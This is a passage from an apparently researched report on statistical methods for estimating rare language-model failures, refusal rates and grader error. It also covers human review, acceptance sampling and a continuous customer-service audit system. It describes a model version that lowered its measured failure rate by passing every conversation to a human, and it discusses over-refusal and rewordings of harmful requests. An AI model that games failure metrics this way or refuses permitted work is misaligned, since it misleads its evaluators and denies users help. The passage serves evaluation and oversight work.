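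The published gains are modest. In one test, on a tiny story-writing model that produced toxic text at a rate of about 1.24 in 100,000, the best version of the method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Its average over 40 trials was within 5% of the direct count, but the standard deviation between trials was larger than the rate itself, so the researchers could learn little from a single trial. Grouping the beginnings at random made the method less efficient than direct sampling. Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, but its failure rates in their main results were 0.25% to 3.8%, high enough to measure by ordinary sampling.

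One advantage of Weighted Ensemble is that testers can reuse its responses if the policy changes. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxic text, the true rate for one prompt rose from 4.4 to 29 per 100,000. Estimates from the old Weighted Ensemble responses were within 15% of the new rate. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original kind of failure gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely produced the responses that only the new definition counted as toxic.

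### One prompt or many

All three methods estimate how often a model fails on a prompt that the tester has already chosen. An overall failure rate of one in 100,000 could mean that every prompt fails once in 100,000 runs, or that one prompt in 100,000 always fails and the rest never do. In the second case, a tester who picks 1,000 prompts at random has about a 1% chance of including a failing prompt. If the sample doesn't include one, even a perfect method will estimate a failure rate of zero for every chosen prompt.

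Real models are somewhere in between, and small changes of wording can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request about once in a million runs, but to the worst of that request's 25 rewordings in 19% of runs.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. They estimate each test prompt's probability of failure, *p*, and fit a line to the ten highest values:

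$$-\ln(-\ln p) = A + B\ln n$$

Here *n* is the number of prompts among which one would expect to find a single prompt at least that bad. The formula implies that each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails once in a million runs and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. That step reduces −ln *p* by a third, and further reductions of a third give the forecasts:

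| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value for the worst prompt, and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. To save computation, most of these tests measured only the probability of one specific harmful sentence and ignored other ways of giving the same information.

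The larger sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test sets, and they contained the same kinds of prompts. Real users may send different kinds, especially if they are trying to get around the model's refusals. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the pattern may reflect the variety of prompts in a dataset more than the range of a model's outputs in a single situation.

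Angell and colleagues replaced the single sentence with importance-sampling estimates and reported accurate forecasts for unseen prompts. But they split the rewordings at random between the test set and the set they were forecasting, so nearly every request probably had versions in both. Their result is good evidence that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, but weaker evidence that it works for new requests.

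### Searching for the bad prompts

Other methods search through the prompts themselves. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models give extremely long responses. Its method starts with random prompts, keeps those whose responses are longest, and varies them to make new prompts whose responses are also above the length cutoff. If each round keeps the top tenth, five rounds reach the longest one in 100,000 responses. The method needs only prompts and responses, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

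This search relies on a measure that rises gradually as responses get closer to the failure. Labelling each response as a refusal or compliance doesn't show which refused prompts came closest to getting an answer, though a score from 0 to 100 might. The method also generates its prompts from random numbers, so they may not resemble what users write. Eshra and colleagues say their results don't estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

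Wang and colleagues estimate the rate of successful attacks across a mixed population of ordinary and malicious users. Their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The estimates also depend heavily on what share of users the tester assumes are malicious.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) studies a simpler problem, estimating how often a small model's most likely next token is a particular rare one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) continues this work for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and so estimated zero. An alternative that used the model's internal activations tended to overestimate, which may be the safer mistake if a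 missed failure would be catastrophic. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center) argues for methods that don't need to find the bad inputs, but tests so far cover only small models and simple outputs.

### Who can use these methods

The methods need different kinds of access to the model, and all of them need a reliable way to recognise the failure.

| Method | Access needed | Main kind of rarity it measures |
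|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights and token probabilities | Rare responses to a chosen prompt |
| ALE | Token probabilities from both versions | Rare responses to a chosen prompt |
| Weighted Ensemble | Ability to continue partial responses; internal activations for the best results | Rare responses to a chosen prompt |
| Forecasting from extremes (Jones and colleagues) | Failure probabilities for many representative prompts, from token probabilities or repeated runs | Unusually risky prompts |
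| Prompt search (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and responses | Rare prompts from an artificial set |

A company can use any of these methods on its own model, and outside researchers can use them on open models if the necessary versions are public. A tester with only ordinary API access to a commercial model is mostly limited to the last two, and forecasting from repeated runs is expensive.

A company could also draw prompts at random from its traffic and use importance sampling to estimate each one's failure probability. Like running each prompt more times, this would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the model's randomness. If most failures come from one prompt in 100,000, the company would still have to examine several hundred thousand prompts to have a good chance of including a few of the bad ones.

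## Errors in labelling refusals

Labelling 100,000 responses by hand, at one a minute, would take one person about 42 working weeks, so software does most of the labelling. If refusals are rare, software that labels 98% of responses correctly can still count three times as many refusals as there are.

### Phrases, graders and people

The cheapest method is phrase matching, in which a program marks a response as a refusal if it contains wording such as "I can't assist". It gives the same text the same label every time. But it misses refusals that use phrases not on its list. Howard and colleagues found that it missed a fifth of Qwen2.5's refusals. It also flags answers that contain a listed phrase. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that opens with "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and then offers advice. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025)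 includes "I don't", which would also catch "I don't see a problem with that". In that study, people reviewed the responses afterwards.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help with cyber defence, compared its phrase matcher with the majority label from human annotators. The two agreed on only 80% of responses, and the phrase matcher counted more refusals.

A grader model reads the whole response, so it can recognise a polite deflection or an answer that begins with sympathy. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators labelled responses to XSTest's prompts. Where all three agreed, the moderation model WildGuard matched their label 96.3% of the time, and phrase matching did so 90.0% of the time. Both figures exclude the hardest responses, on which the annotators disagreed. The paper's examples of these are partial answers,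 which WildGuard labelled as refusals.

Other graders do much worse. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which studies how safety training affects models' cultural knowledge, used phrase matching and a small grader, Gemma 3 4B. Three annotators reread 500 responses that the grader had labelled as refusals and judged by majority vote that 136 (27%) contained a substantive answer. A rule-based check that agreed well with the annotators marked 36.5% of all 218,901 supposed refusals as probably mislabelled. The number of real refusals that the grader missed is unknown.

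A grader may also refuse to label a response, because it has had safety training too and the text may be alarming. Depending on the software that reads the grader's reply, this refusal may be mistaken for a label. In *The Instability of Safety*, the software took as the label whichever of "refuse", "partial" or "comply" appeared first, ignoring case. It would have recorded a grader's reply of "I refuse to evaluate this" as a refusal by the model under test, and "The assistant did not comply" as compliance.

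Software labels are usually judged against human labels, but human annotators also disagree with each other. In the check by Howard and colleagues, pairs of annotators gave the same label to 82 to 90% of responses. The automatic labels matched each annotator's 88 to 90% of the time, so on this sample the software differed from people about as often as people differed from each other. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) recommends a statistical test of whether a grader can replace human annotators. It adds that if the grader fails, the cause may be the instructions or people's own assumptions about what counts as a refusal.

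### Rare refusals and false alarms

A labeller's sensitivity is the share of true refusals that it marks as refusals, and its specificity is the share of non-refusals that it marks as non-refusals. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, and a company runs it on 100,000 responses, of which 1,000 are refusals.

| | Grader marks refusal | Grader marks non-refusal | Total |
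|---|---|---|---|
| True refusals | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Non-refusals | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,930 | 97,070 | 100,000 |

The true refusal rate is 1%, but the grader reports 2.9%. Only 950 of its 2,930 flagged cases, about a third, are refusals. The grader mislabels only 2% of non-refusals, but non-refusals outnumber refusals 99 to 1. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, because the grader labels 98% of responses correctly. A program that never marked anything as a refusal would score 99%.

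With a different true rate, the same grader gives very different results:

| True refusal rate | Reported rate | Flagged cases that are refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 32% |
| 10% | 11.3% | 84% |
| 50% | 48.5% | 98% |
| 90% | 85.7% | 99.8% |

The reported refusal rate is too high when refusals are rare and too low when they are common. For this grader, the errors cancel out at a true refusal rate of about 29%. A check of ordinary traffic would therefore tend to overstate refusals, and a test on harmful prompts would tend to understate them.

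False alarms also obscure improvements. If a new version of the model halves the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, the reported rate falls by only about a sixth, from 2.9% to 2.5%.

### Correcting the reported rate

If the company knows the grader's sensitivity (*Se*) and specificity (*Sp*), it can work backwards to the true rate *r*. The reported rate consists of the refusals that the grader catches plus the non-refusals that it wrongly flags:

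$$r_{\text{obs}} = r \cdot Se + (1-r)(1-Sp)$$

Collecting the terms that contain *r* gives

$$r_{\text{obs}} = r\,(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$$

and solving for *r* gives the correction:

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{obs}} + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For the imaginary grader this is (0.0293 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0093 / 0.93, or exactly 1%.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and statisticians have long used it to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model graders. They point out that nobody knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity. The company has to estimate both by having people label some of the same responses, and any error in those estimates carries over into the corrected rate.

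When refusals are rare, the corrected refusal rate depends far more on the labeller's specificity than on its sensitivity. With a reported rate of 2.93% and a sensitivity of 95%, the corrected rate is 1.5% if specificity is 98.5%, 1% if it is 98%, 0.5% if it is 97.5%, and negative if it is 97%. With specificity held at 98%, lowering sensitivity from 95% to 90% only raises the corrected rate from 1% to 1.06%.

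The interval around the corrected rate must therefore reflect the size of the human check. The approximate variance is

$$\frac{\dfrac{r_{\text{obs}}(1-r_{\text{obs}})}{n} + (1-r)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + r^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of responses that the grader labelled, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of non-refusals and refusals in the human check. Suppose the company measured specificity on 1,000 non-refusals and sensitivity on 100 refusals. An interval based only on the sampling error in the 100,000 graded responses would run from 0.9% to 1.1%. The full formula gives 0.1% to 1.9%, and 98% of the variance comes from the specificity term. Grading another million responses would barely narrow the interval, but checking 10,000 non-refusals would narrow it to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

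Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot, such as ten refusals and ten non-refusals, to decide how to divide the remaining human labels between the two. At a 1% refusal rate, the best split for this grader is about 64 non-refusals for every refusal.

### Making better use of human labels

The correction can make the estimate less precise than using human labels alone. If people label 1,100 randomly chosen responses, the standard error at a 1% refusal rate is 0.30 percentage points. With the correction formula, the same number of human labels and 100,000 graded responses give a standard error of 0.48 points, because the grader's false-alarm rate (2%) is higher than the refusal rate the company wants to measure.

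Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it in a form equivalent to

$$\hat{r} = r_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(g_{\text{all}} - g_{\text{human}})$$

where $g_{\text{all}}$ is the share of all responses that the grader flags, and $g_{\text{human}}$ is the share that it flags among the responses people have labelled. Suppose people find refusals in 1.2% of their sample, and the grader flags 3.2% of that sample but only 2.93% of everything. The sample probably contains slightly too many refusals, so the estimate should come down. The company sets λ to make the variance as small as possible. Here the best value is about 0.32, and the estimate becomes 1.1%. For a useless grader the best λ would be about zero, which leaves the human result unchanged.

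The company could also use the grader's labels to draw a stratified sample. Instead of 1,100 random responses, people would read 300 that the grader flagged and 800 that it didn't, and the company would weight each group's results by that group's share of all responses.

| Use of 1,100 human labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Correction formula: 1,000 non-refusals and 100 refusals | 0.48 points |
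| Random responses, grader ignored | 0.30 points |
| Random responses, adjusted with PPI++ | 0.25 points |
| 300 flagged and 800 unflagged responses, weighted | 0.11 points |

The last figure is a little optimistic, because the 800 unflagged responses will often contain no refusals, and by the rule of three the refusal rate among unflagged responses could still be as high as about 0.4%. If people find 97 refusals in the 300 flagged responses and none in the 800, the true rate is probably between about 0.8% and 1.5%, which is still considerably better than the other designs.

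The correction formula has one advantage over the alternatives. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid when the refusal rate in the new data differs from the rate in the human check, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A company could then measure sensitivity and specificity once and use them every month. The share of flagged cases that are refusals can't be reused because it changes whenever the refusal rate does.

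### When one model is easier to grade than another

It is doubtful that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, particularly when a company compares two models. Suppose models A and B both refuse 1% of requests, but B adds fewer warnings to its answers, so the grader's specificity is 99% on B and 98% on A. The grader labels 2.9% of A's responses and 1.9% of B's as refusals. If the company corrects both figures with the specificity it measured on A, it gets 1% for A and slightly less than zero for B, and would conclude that B never refuses.

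Fiedler found an error of this sort in real data, though on exam questions rather than refusals. Two language models graded the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a standard multiple-choice test. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by *J* = *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. One grader's *J* on maths questions was 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's, but on biology questions it was 0.18 for Gemma's and 0.53 for Qwen's. Assuming the same error rates for both models made one comparison favour the wrong model with high confidence.

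The correction formula divides by *J*, so a low value magnifies every error. Refusals are usually easier to grade than biology, so the effect should be smaller. But the company still needs human labels for each model to check this, which removes much of the saving from reusing labels.

### Agreement between two graders

Some studies compare one grader with another instead of with people. The two graders in *The Instability of Safety*, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed on 89.1% of the 35,005 responses that both labelled. Because most of the responses were refusals, the two would often agree by chance. Llama labelled 87.0% of the responses REFUSE, and Haiku labelled 80.4% REFUSE. If each had assigned labels at random with its own frequencies, both would have chosen REFUSE 0.870 × 0.804 = 69.9% of the time, and the other two labels would bring the total expected agreement to 71.2%.

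Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers exceed this chance agreement, as a share of the most they could exceed it by:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.891 - 0.712}{1 - 0.712} = 0.62$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Larsen calls 0.62 substantial, a common term for values between 0.6 and 0.8, but this agreement was too low for counting harmful answers. Of the 3,453 responses that at least one grader labelled COMPLY, both graders chose that label for only 1,417 (41%). Haiku chose COMPLY about 50% more often than Llama, and almost a third of the responses Haiku labelled COMPLY were refusals according to Llama.

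The choice of grader also affected the measured consistency. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 32% according to the Llama grader and 27.3% according to Haiku. When Larsen used only the responses on which the graders agreed, the average flip rate for the two models whose responses both graders had labelled fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Grading errors may not have caused the whole drop, because graders are most likely to disagree about borderline responses, and excluding those also removes real changes in the model's behaviour.

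Kappa depends on how common refusals are. Compared with perfect labels, the imaginary grader with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity has a kappa of 0.93 on a set that is half refusals but only 0.48 on traffic with 1% refusals, even though its *J* is 0.93 in both cases. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies have similar refusal rates.

Two graders can agree and both be wrong, especially if they learned from similar data, so high agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than high agreement with people.

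### Different labels for the same text

A grader can also give different labels to identical responses. Haiku did this for 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 responses. Larsen ran Haiku at the default temperature of 1, so some randomness was to be expected. The difference between the two models is another reason not to assume that a grader's error rates on one model's responses will be the same on another's.

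Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found the same default in aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its grader without setting a temperature, so the provider applied 1.0. Verdicts on responses near the boundary between pass and fail changed between identical runs, and disagreement on a single item reached about 50% over 20 runs. If a company releases a model only when it passes, the result for such an item could depend on chance.

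Setting the temperature to 0 made these changes less common but didn't end them. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, one or two of seven borderline items still got different verdicts, even when Tamba forced the grader to take the most likely token every time. Because these items were borderline, the result doesn't show what share of ordinary labels would change. Some graders, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, don't accept a temperature setting. Tamba recommends reporting how often a grader disagrees with itself alongside the scores.

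A perfectly repeatable grader can still be wrong. If it labels every apology as a refusal, setting the temperature to 0 only makes it repeat the mistake.

A company can run the grader more than once and combine the labels, but the error rates depend on how it combines them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) asked a Llama grader twice about each response and counted a refusal if either answer was yes. This rule catches more refusals but also produces more false alarms. If the imaginary grader's errors were independent, the rule would raise its reported rate from 2.9% to 4.9% when the true rate is 1%. Requiring two yeses would instead give 0.9%, and 96% of the flagged cases would be refusals. In practice a grader tends to repeat its mistakes, so either rule would have a smaller effect. The study's purpose was to remove refusals before analysing the remaining data,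 and for that a missed refusal may well be worse than a lost answer.

### What a human check can establish

Howard and colleagues labelled refusals by majority vote among WildGuard and two other small moderation models. In a check of 50 responses, this panel matched the majority label of three annotators on 45, with a kappa of 0.80. The annotators couldn't see the panel's labels. The Wilson interval is about 79% to 96%, so the panel could be wrong about anywhere from one response in 25 to one in five. Doubling the sample narrows the interval only somewhat. The grader in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) matched human labels on 95 of 100 responses, which gives an interval of 89% to 98%.

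WildGuard alone matched the human majority on 48 of Howard and colleagues' 50 responses, three more than the majority vote of WildGuard and two other models. This is only weak evidence that adding the other two made the labels worse. The methods differed only on the three responses where those two outvoted WildGuard, and if neither method were better, one of them would still be right on all three a quarter of the time.

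The sample contained 25 responses that the panel had labelled as refusals and 25 that it hadn't. All five errors were false alarms, so 20 of the 25 supposed refusals (80%) were real. That figure applies to the researchers' test data, in which the panel labelled nearly half of the responses as refusals, but not to ordinary traffic. The panel flagged five of the 30 responses that people considered non-refusals, or 17%. At that rate, in traffic with 1% refusals, only about 6% of the responses it flagged would be real refusals. It would probably do better, because the test prompts either were harmful or resembled harmful ones, and answers to everyday questions are less likely to look like refusals. To measure its accuracy on ordinary traffic, people would have to read flagged responses from that traffic.

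A balanced sample is still useful for finding missed refusals. If the company had people read 50 random responses from traffic with a 1% refusal rate, there would be a 60% chance that none was a refusal, in which case the check could not measure sensitivity. Measuring specificity requires a much larger sample. It takes about 3,000 non-refusals to measure a specificity of 98% to within half a percentage point.

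Haq and Saldías audited their phrase list on 504 responses, divided equally among four topics, with two people reviewing each response. All 168 responses that the list flagged were refusals under the study's broad definition. Among the other 336, one reviewer found three missed refusals and the other found two. They report a precision (the share of flagged responses that were refusals) of 100% and an average recall (sensitivity) of 98.5%.

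The precision is convincing for this study, but it depends heavily on the task. The researchers built the list after looking at 250 sample prompts, and it includes "please provide" and "I don't understand", which rarely belong in a one-sentence completion of a Wikipedia article. If the list were used on a general chatbot's answers, "please provide" would also flag many ordinary ones, such as a draft letter asking a customer for documents.

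The 98.5% is too high for Gemma's responses as a whole, because the audit included far more flagged cases than a random sample would. Qwen, the study's other model, had no flagged responses, so the sample must have contained 168 flagged and 168 unflagged responses from Gemma. In the full data, the list flagged only 1,743 of Gemma's 13,206 responses. If all three missed refusals were Gemma's, about 1.8% of its unflagged responses were refusals, or about 205 of 11,463. The list's sensitivity for Gemma was then 1,743 / (1,743 + 205), or about 89%. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on three cases, and its interval runs from about 75% to 96%. If the missed refusals were Qwen's instead, the list's sensitivity for Gemma would be higher, but Qwen's reported refusal rate of zero would be wrong.

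## How reviewers judge a sample

Even if a grader identified refusals perfectly, a company would still need someone to judge whether each decision was right under the policy and to decide what to do about the wrong ones.

Reviewers can easily confuse a refusal with a correct response. In the multilingual tests that Vij and colleagues describe, models sometimes told the user an activity was illegal and suggested a legal alternative, without openly refusing. Annotators had to mark these responses as acceptable but not refusals, and the researchers think this may have caused disagreements.

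### A review step by step

Suppose a company wants to review 200 refusals by its medicines chatbot. It first writes down the policy, with examples of questions the bot should answer, should refuse, and borderline cases, so that reviewers don't each apply their own standard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeated the text labelling from 14 political science papers, found that clarifying vague instructions reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable language models.

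The company also needs new cases to test whether reviewers understand the policy, because reviewers may just remember the answers to the examples. For example, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* tests its grader on 100 responses, none of which are among the 25 examples in the grader's instructions.

Two reviewers read each case without seeing each other's verdict, which catches individual mistakes. If each misjudges 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about 1%. They will disagree about 18%, and if an equally reliable third reviewer decides those, the final verdict will be wrong in 2.8% of cases. A second reviewer helps much less if both misread the policy in the same way.

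The reviewers then resolve their disagreements and note the cause of each. If one of them overlooked a sentence in the conversation, they only need to correct a label. If both readings of the policy were reasonable, the company has to clarify the policy, and the reviewers have to reread any earlier cases that the change affects. Otherwise, some labels will follow the old policy and some the new one.

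Some cases will stay uncertain, and the company should count them separately so that the result doesn't look more precise than it is. If the reviewers judge 160 of the 200 refusals right and 20 wrong but can't settle the other 20, the share of wrong refusals is between 10% and 20%, before allowing for sampling error. Dropping the unsettled cases would give a misleadingly exact 11%. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* likewise recommends reporting bounds when a text has no single correct label.

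Before anyone reads the sample, the company should also decide what result would make it act. If it waits, people can choose a threshold that suits the result, or explain away a few awkward cases.

### Hiding the grader's label

Reviewers who see the grader's label first tend to adopt it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers, who marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some saw themes suggested by a language model and accepted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers used these labels to test the model, its measured performance rose significantly.

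The suggestions didn't save time either. In the main set of excerpts, workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although some of the extra time was spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers.

The experiment didn't involve refusals, but judging a borderline refusal also requires interpretation, so a similar effect is likely. If a grader mislabels cautious answers as refusals, reviewers who see its labels may confirm the mistakes and report that the grader is accurate.

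*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a better procedure, in which one researcher labelled 100 responses in shuffled order without seeing the model's name or the two graders' verdicts. The sample deliberately included many cases that the graders were likely to get wrong. The human label matched the graders' label in 81 of the 89 cases where the graders agreed with each other. In seven of the eight mismatches, the graders had counted the answer as a refusal or a partial answer. The paper leaves out the 11 cases on which the graders disagreed, and with only one annotator it can't show how often a second person would have chosen a different label.

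The grader's labels are still useful once people have made their own decisions. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels personal attributes of speakers, showed annotators a model's output only after their first judgement. An expert then reviewed the disagreements, and in several cases the model had found something the annotators had missed.

### Reading only refusals

All 200 cases in the medicines review are refusals, so the reviewers can find over-refusals but not wrongful compliance. If the bot told someone how to misuse a sedative, the reviewers would not see that conversation. The company might loosen its rules to fix the over-refusals without knowing that the bot already answers requests it should refuse.

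To find wrongful compliance, people have to read answers too, and they may need to read many. Suppose the bot had 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 contain refusals and 99,000 contain only answers. If reviewers read 300 of the answered conversations and find nothing wrong, the rule of three still allows a wrongful answer in up to 1% of them. That would be 990 conversations, almost as many as all the refusals. To be 95% confident that there are no more than 100, the reviewers need to read

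$$n \approx \frac{3 \times 99{,}000}{100} = 2{,}970$$

answered conversations without finding a wrongful answer. At one a minute, that takes about 50 hours. If they find one, they need a sample of about 4,700 to establish the same limit.

Concentrating on risky topics makes wrongful answers easier to find. Suppose software flags 2,000 of the answered conversations as risky. If reviewers read 300 of those and find no problems, they can conclude that the group contains at most about 20 wrongful answers. But they can't set any limit for the other 97,000 conversations without reading some of those too, and they would need to read about 3,600 to show that there are no more than 80 wrongful answers among them. The company can avoid most of that work only if it has other evidence that the software rarely misses a risky conversation.

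### Passing or failing a batch

Factories have a similar problem when they receive a delivery of parts and can't test every one. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a fixed number of parts and accepts the whole batch if no more than a certain number are defective. A company could treat a month's refusals as a batch, read 50 of them, and pass the system if at most two are wrong. If a share *p* of all the refusals are wrong, the probability of passing is

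$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{50}{k}p^k(1-p)^{50-k}$$

The table compares this plan with a stricter one and a larger one.

| True share of refusals that are wrong | Read 50, allow 2 wrong | Read 50, allow none | Read 200, allow 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% pass | 61% | 95% |
| 2% | 92% | 36% | 63% |
| 5% | 54% | 8% | 3% |
| 10% | 11% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

With 50 cases and two allowed errors, a system that is wrong in 5% of its refusals passes slightly more often than it fails. A pass is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 10%, but it can't distinguish 1% from 5%. Even if all 50 refusals are right, up to about 6% of the whole batch could be wrong. A stricter test that allows no errors would fail even a system with a 1% error rate in 39% of months. To tell 1% from 5% reliably, the company has to read more cases.

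The probabilities assume a single attempt. If the company draws another 50 refusals whenever a review fails, a system with a 5% share has a 79% chance of passing within two attempts. A rule fixed in advance should therefore cover what happens after a failure.

The plan also doesn't take the number of refusals into account. If the bot's refusals rise from 1,000 a month to 10,000, and 2% are wrong in both months, the chance of passing stays the same while wrongly refused conversations rise from 20 to 200.

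### Continuous review of customer service

Some companies now have software do most of the reviewing. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs around the clock at Keeta, a food-delivery business owned by the Chinese company Meituan. The system checks conversations in which a language model handles refunds, late deliveries and other complaints, looking for any failure to follow the company's procedures, including unnecessary or missing transfers to human staff.

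A screening model ranks the conversations by how likely they are to contain a failure. The system then selects three groups for close review: the highest-ranked conversations, those near the screening threshold, and some that look harmless or unusual. The last group may reveal kinds of failure that the screening model doesn't detect.

For each selected conversation, an analyst program compares what the customer wanted with what the model did and what the rules required, and links every conclusion to evidence in the log. A separate reviewer program then challenges the analysis. Neither program has access to the customer's rating or the version of the model that replied, since this information could influence the verdict. If the evidence neither confirms a failure nor shows that the behaviour was correct, the case counts as inconclusive.

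Jiang and colleagues describe a conversation in which the model followed its rules but appeared to fail. A frustrated customer wanted a refund for a cancelled order, but the model never gave the order's status, and the app suggested an order from the wrong merchant. Because the software hadn't identified the order, the rules allowed the model only to ask the customer to select it. The reviewer rejected the first analysis, but after a correction it accepted that the model had behaved as expected. The inspection took 26 minutes.

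In another case that CARE confirmed as a failure, the customer named the right merchant, but the model looked up an order from a different one. The customer corrected the model, but the next confirmation card still showed the wrong order.

The system divides the number of confirmed failures by the number of conversations it started with. Suppose it starts with 1,000 conversations and closely reviews 200, of which 20 are confirmed failures, 150 are correct and 30 are inconclusive. The reported rate is 2%. It would be 5% if all the inconclusive cases were failures. Nobody knows how many failures are among the 800 conversations it didn't review closely.

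Jiang and colleagues call the rate of confirmed failures a conservative lower bound. That is true only if the confirmed failures are real, and the researchers haven't yet reported a comparison with human labels. The same outside language model does the screening, analysis and review, so a second review may repeat the first one's mistakes. The rate can also fall because the screening model has become worse at finding failures.

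The researchers compare versions of the customer-service model on the same 559 simulated cases. Over five rounds of training, the confirmed failure rate fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. One experimental version had an even lower rate, 1.88%, because it passed every conversation to a human in the first turn and so had few chances to make a mistake. It completed only 15.1% of its tasks correctly, compared with 94.1% for the version the company deployed.

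CARE's rule for releasing a new version would reject such a model, because it scores each version by averaging the share of tasks completed correctly with the share of conversations without a confirmed failure. The new version must score at least as well as the current one, then do well in a live comparison and get a person's approval. But averaging can hide a decline in one measure. Between the last two versions, the share of tasks completed correctly fell by 1.07 percentage points, but the failure rate fell by 2.14 points, so the score rose. A company that checks refusals could set separate limits for over-refusal and wrongful compliance, so that an improvement in one can't offset a serious worsening of the other.

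CARE looks for the cause of a failure before using it to retrain the model. The fault may lie in the model, its instructions, a tool, the computing infrastructure or the review itself. If a safety classifier blocked a harmless question, retraining the model won't fix the refusal, and if the reviewer was wrong, the company should correct the label. CARE also judges each conversation by the policy in force at the time, so a later rule change doesn't turn an old decision into a mistake.

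### When an audit misses cases

Williams and colleagues set their threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour by assuming that auditors never miss one that occurs at least ten times in a sample. A behaviour at that threshold occurs 20 times per sample on average, and auditors who met this assumption would have a 0.5% chance of missing it.

Suppose instead that auditors recognise each occurrence with probability *R*, and need to recognise ten before they see a pattern. The average number they recognise is then 20*R*, and the chance that they miss the behaviour is

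$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_{k=0}^{9}\frac{e^{-20R}(20R)^k}{k!}$$

| Share of occurrences recognised | Average number recognised | Chance of missing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 18 | 1.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 7% |
| 50% | 10 | 46% |

Auditors who recognise half the occurrences of a behaviour would have almost a 50% chance of missing it entirely if it occurred at the threshold rate. With ten such behaviours, the most OpenAI's rule allows for, they would almost certainly miss at least one.

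Auditors are much less likely to miss the behaviour if they investigate sooner. If three recognised cases prompted them to search for more, the chance of missing it would be about 0.3%, even if they recognised only half the occurrences.

A larger sample also helps if auditors are equally likely to recognise every occurrence of the behaviour. Auditors who recognise half the occurrences would be as likely to find the behaviour in twice as many conversations as perfect auditors would be in the original sample. But if they always recognise some kinds of misbehaviour and never recognise others, reading more conversations won't reveal the kinds they miss. A company can measure this by hiding known examples of several kinds among the cases and counting how many of each kind the auditors find.

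The same problem affects small reviews of refusals. Suppose 10% of the refusals are wrong, and the system passes if reviewers find no more than two errors in a sample of 50. If reviewers notice only half of the wrong refusals, the system will pass 54% of the time instead of 11%.

### When trained raters disagree

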